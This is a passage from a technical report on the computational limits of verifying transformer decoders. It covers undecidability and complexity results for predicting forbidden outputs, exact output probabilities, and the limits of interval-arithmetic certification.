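*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows how a decoder can simulate a Turing machine using one token per machine step. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction its head moved. The network uses these records to reconstruct the symbol now under the head. This theorem covers runs of at most polynomial length, but *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) lists others without this limit, including one for softmax attention with precision that grows with the logarithm of the length.

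Suppose a verifier could always determine whether a decoder ever emits a token called BAD. For any program P, one could build a decoder that records P's steps as tokens and emits BAD if and only if P stops. The verifier could then determine whether P stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program, so such a verifier cannot exist.

The argument holds even for a single prompt with no uncertainty about any token, so the difficulty comes entirely from the unlimited length. If the decoder emits BAD, running it for long enough will show this, but no method can confirm in every case that BAD will never appear. For some decoders a proof is still possible, for example through an invariant.

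Limiting the number of tokens would not help if the network could compute for an unlimited time between them. *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026) constructs transformers that carry out L machine steps per token by applying the same block L times.

Checking a finished text can be much easier than predicting it. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that, for models that can write any finite text, a program can block exactly the forbidden texts if and only if the rule that defines them is decidable. A ban on BAD is decidable, so a filter can enforce it even if nobody can predict whether the decoder will emit BAD. A rule about what the code in a text does when run may be undecidable even for finished texts. If texts have a maximum length, the forbidden ones form a finite list, so an exact filter exists in principle, although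 compiling the list may be impractical.

### Fixed precision and a finite window

Real decoders use fixed numerical precision and a limited context window, the stretch of text the network can read at once. Fixed precision alone does not make the problem decidable. *Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) proves that a transformer with fixed precision and a fixed number of parameters can simulate any Turing machine if its window can grow. The proof uses attention that puts all its weight on the highest score. *Softmax Transformers are Turing-Complete* (2025) extends Turing completeness to softmax attention, but multiplies the attention scores by the logarithm of the text's length.

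Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that a growing window describes a family of models, one for each length, while a deployed model has one window. The power of a deployed system then depends on what its software does with a text that no longer fits:

| Treatment of long texts | Computing power of the system |
|---|---|
| A summary replaces the older text | at most that of a machine with constant memory |
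| The text is a queue: the model reads the front, and each new token joins the back as the first one leaves | a machine with memory proportional to the input |
| The model reads and writes external memory | a Turing machine |

With either of the first two methods, one can decide in principle whether a greedy decoder ever emits BAD on a given input. The system has finitely many configurations, so one must eventually recur, and from then on the system repeats the same tokens forever. If BAD has not appeared by then, it never will. But the first recurrence may take too long to reach in practice. If the next token depends on the last 1,000 tokens from a 50,000-token vocabulary, there are about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ possible windows.

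For these systems the problem is decidable, but the worst case takes a very large amount of computation. Li and Wang prove that a fixed-precision transformer with a window of length s can solve exactly the problems that a Turing machine solves with memory proportional to s. Predicting whether such a decoder ever emits BAD is therefore PSPACE-hard even for one known prompt, though with a modest limit T one could simply run the decoder.

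Limiting the number of steps helps little if the limit is very large. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), the depth of a transformer that simulates a Turing machine grows only with the logarithm of the maximum number of steps. Doubling the limit therefore adds a roughly constant number of layers but may double the number of steps the verifier has to follow.

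The undecidability result itself still applies to systems with external memory, if one treats that memory as unlimited.

### Searching all texts that a transformer can read

Most complexity results for transformers concern whether a network that accepts or rejects texts accepts any text at all. This question matters when φ depends on a classifier, because a verifier might try to prove that the classifier accepts no harmful text, whatever the decoder writes. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) lists only two exceptions to the general neglect of transformer verification, both on robustness, but there are now several results on the broader question of whether a transformer accepts any text.

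*Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) proves that the question is undecidable for a class of transformers common in theoretical work. In the proof, the input text describes an arrangement of tiles, and the transformer checks whether neighbouring tiles match. The question becomes decidable if the text has a maximum length n, but its complexity depends on how n counts towards the problem's size. If n itself counts, the problem is NP-complete, with the text as the certificate. If only the number of digits in n counts, so that a limit of 1,000,000 tokens adds just seven to the size, the problem is complete for NEXPTIME, the counterpart of NP that allows certificates of exponential length.

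Fixed precision also makes the question decidable without a length limit, though Sälzer and colleagues show that it remains NEXPTIME-hard if the transformer can use arbitrary position encodings. In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) instead study transformers in which each attention head selects a single position. For these transformers the problem is EXPSPACE-complete, so solving it can take exponential memory.

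The proof shows that a small transformer can check a count up to 2 to the power 2ᴺ, which has 309 digits when N = 10. The shortest text that such a transformer accepts can be about 2 to the power 2ᴺ tokens long, which is too long to write down as a certificate.

Alsmann and Lange (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Satisfiability in State Space Models*, found a similar pattern for state space models, the recurrent family that includes Mamba. Deciding whether some input makes the model accept is undecidable in general, NP-complete when inputs have a maximum length n that counts towards the problem size, and PSPACE-complete for fixed precision with a modest bit width.

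A decoder with a modest maximum length avoids these higher classes, because the classifier only has to judge texts of up to T tokens. Proving that the classifier handles every possible text correctly can therefore be much harder than proving the original property of the decoder.

### Exact probabilities

Under sampling, the probability of a property is the sum of the probabilities of all texts that have it. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a text of T tokens that ends in "love". Computing this probability for an autoregressive model requires summing over roughly Vᵀ texts, where V is the vocabulary size. If the decoder sampled each token independently of the others, the network would output this probability directly.

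The relevant complexity class is #P, which contains the problem of counting a formula's solutions. Counting is at least as hard as deciding whether a solution exists, and probably much harder. Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove that computing the probability that a text has a given length is #P-hard. For a formula with m variables, their model works as follows:

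1. It writes m random bits, each with probability one half.
2. If the bits satisfy the formula, it ends the text immediately.
3. Otherwise it writes one more token and then ends the text.

The probability that the end marker comes at position m + 1 is therefore the number of solutions divided by 2ᵐ. For example, four of the eight possible assignments satisfy the formula "(a or b) and (not a or c)", so the probability is 0.5. Anyone who could compute such probabilities exactly could count the solutions of any formula.

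Pachet and Roy's model can be any program that computes next-token probabilities quickly, but a neural network can do the same check. *Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks And its Security Applications* (2019) turns any formula into a binarised network with one neuron per clause and one more to combine them. A softmax can't produce a probability of exactly 1, but rounding still recovers the exact count if the logit gap between the intended tokens and the others is large enough. For 100 variables, a gap of 80 suffices because it makes the total error smaller than half of 2⁻¹⁰⁰.

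Checking a tolerance δ is just as hard in general. If a verifier could always determine whether a probability is at most δ, we could find the exact probability by binary search on δ. For 100 variables, 101 answers would determine the count.

Estimating the probability of a violation is much easier than computing it exactly. For one prompt, about 18,500 sampled texts are enough to estimate it to within 0.01 with 95 percent confidence, whatever the text length or vocabulary size. The hardness result therefore matters mainly for exact values and very small tolerances. Some statistical questions need far more samples. The test in *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), which checks whether a distribution over texts matches a given one, needs a number of samples that grows slightly faster than the number of possible texts, which is already 2.5 billion for two-token texts with a vocabulary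 of 50,000 tokens.

Exact computation is also easy for some models. Pachet and Roy note that if the next-token probabilities depend on a small, bounded state, a program can add up the texts that share a state instead of listing them. The three-token example used earlier to illustrate BEAVER is of this kind, because its probabilities depend only on whether the text is still empty. The probability of never emitting D is

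0.3 + 0.6 × 0.7 / (1 - 0.2) = 0.825,

where the division by 0.8 adds up texts with any number of A's.

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (2023) proves that counting the inputs on which a network violates a property is #P-complete even for ordinary networks that don't generate text. Verifying a text decoder therefore moves to a harder class because sampling makes it necessary to ask for a probability, not because of the decoding loop. For an input region, the verifier must also search for the z with the highest probability of a violation.

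### What interval arithmetic cannot certify

NP-hardness limits every method on some networks, but it doesn't settle whether one could train networks that a fast method always verifies. *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) proves that interval arithmetic cannot fully certify any ReLU network on the dataset {-2, 0, 2}, where 0 has a positive label and the other two points have negative ones. Full certification means proving the right label for every interval of radius below 1 around a data point.

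The function g from the start of the report gives an example. Let

f(x) = 1 - g(x) = 1 - ReLU(x) - ReLU(-x).

The function f equals 1 - |x|, so it is positive whenever |x| < 1. On the interval [-r, r], its true minimum is 1 - r, but interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of 1 - 2r, which proves that f is positive only when r is below 0.5.

Other weights can improve on this radius, but none work for every radius below 1. A network that labels all of these intervals correctly must output 0 at both x = -1 and x = 1, because the label changes there. Mirman and colleagues prove that whenever a network gives two inputs the same output, the range that interval arithmetic computes for some smaller interval strictly between them also contains that output. Here, that range contains 0, although the network's actual outputs on the smaller interval are all positive.

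In a text decoder, f could be token A's score minus token B's score. Then, whatever weights training produced, there would be some regions where the decoder always emits A but interval arithmetic still keeps B as a candidate.

The theorem only rules out certifying every radius up to the limit. Mirman and colleagues cite an earlier theorem showing that suitable networks can make interval bounds as accurate as desired. But they prove a stronger negative result for networks with one hidden layer. No such network can be certified on nine or more points with alternating labels when the required radius is half the distance to the label boundary.

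Both results concern intervals computed without splitting the region, and they extend to other bounded monotonic activation functions. The proof does not cover activations such as the absolute value. Splitting the region at x = 0 also removes the error in the example.

Tighter relaxations avoid the limit for functions of one variable. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (2023) proves that bounding several neurons together is exact for suitable one-layer networks, which can represent every continuous piecewise linear function of one variable. With more variables, the convex-set failure described earlier occurs again. Mao and colleagues show that a verifier can overcome it by splitting the region into convex pieces or rewriting the network in an equivalent form.
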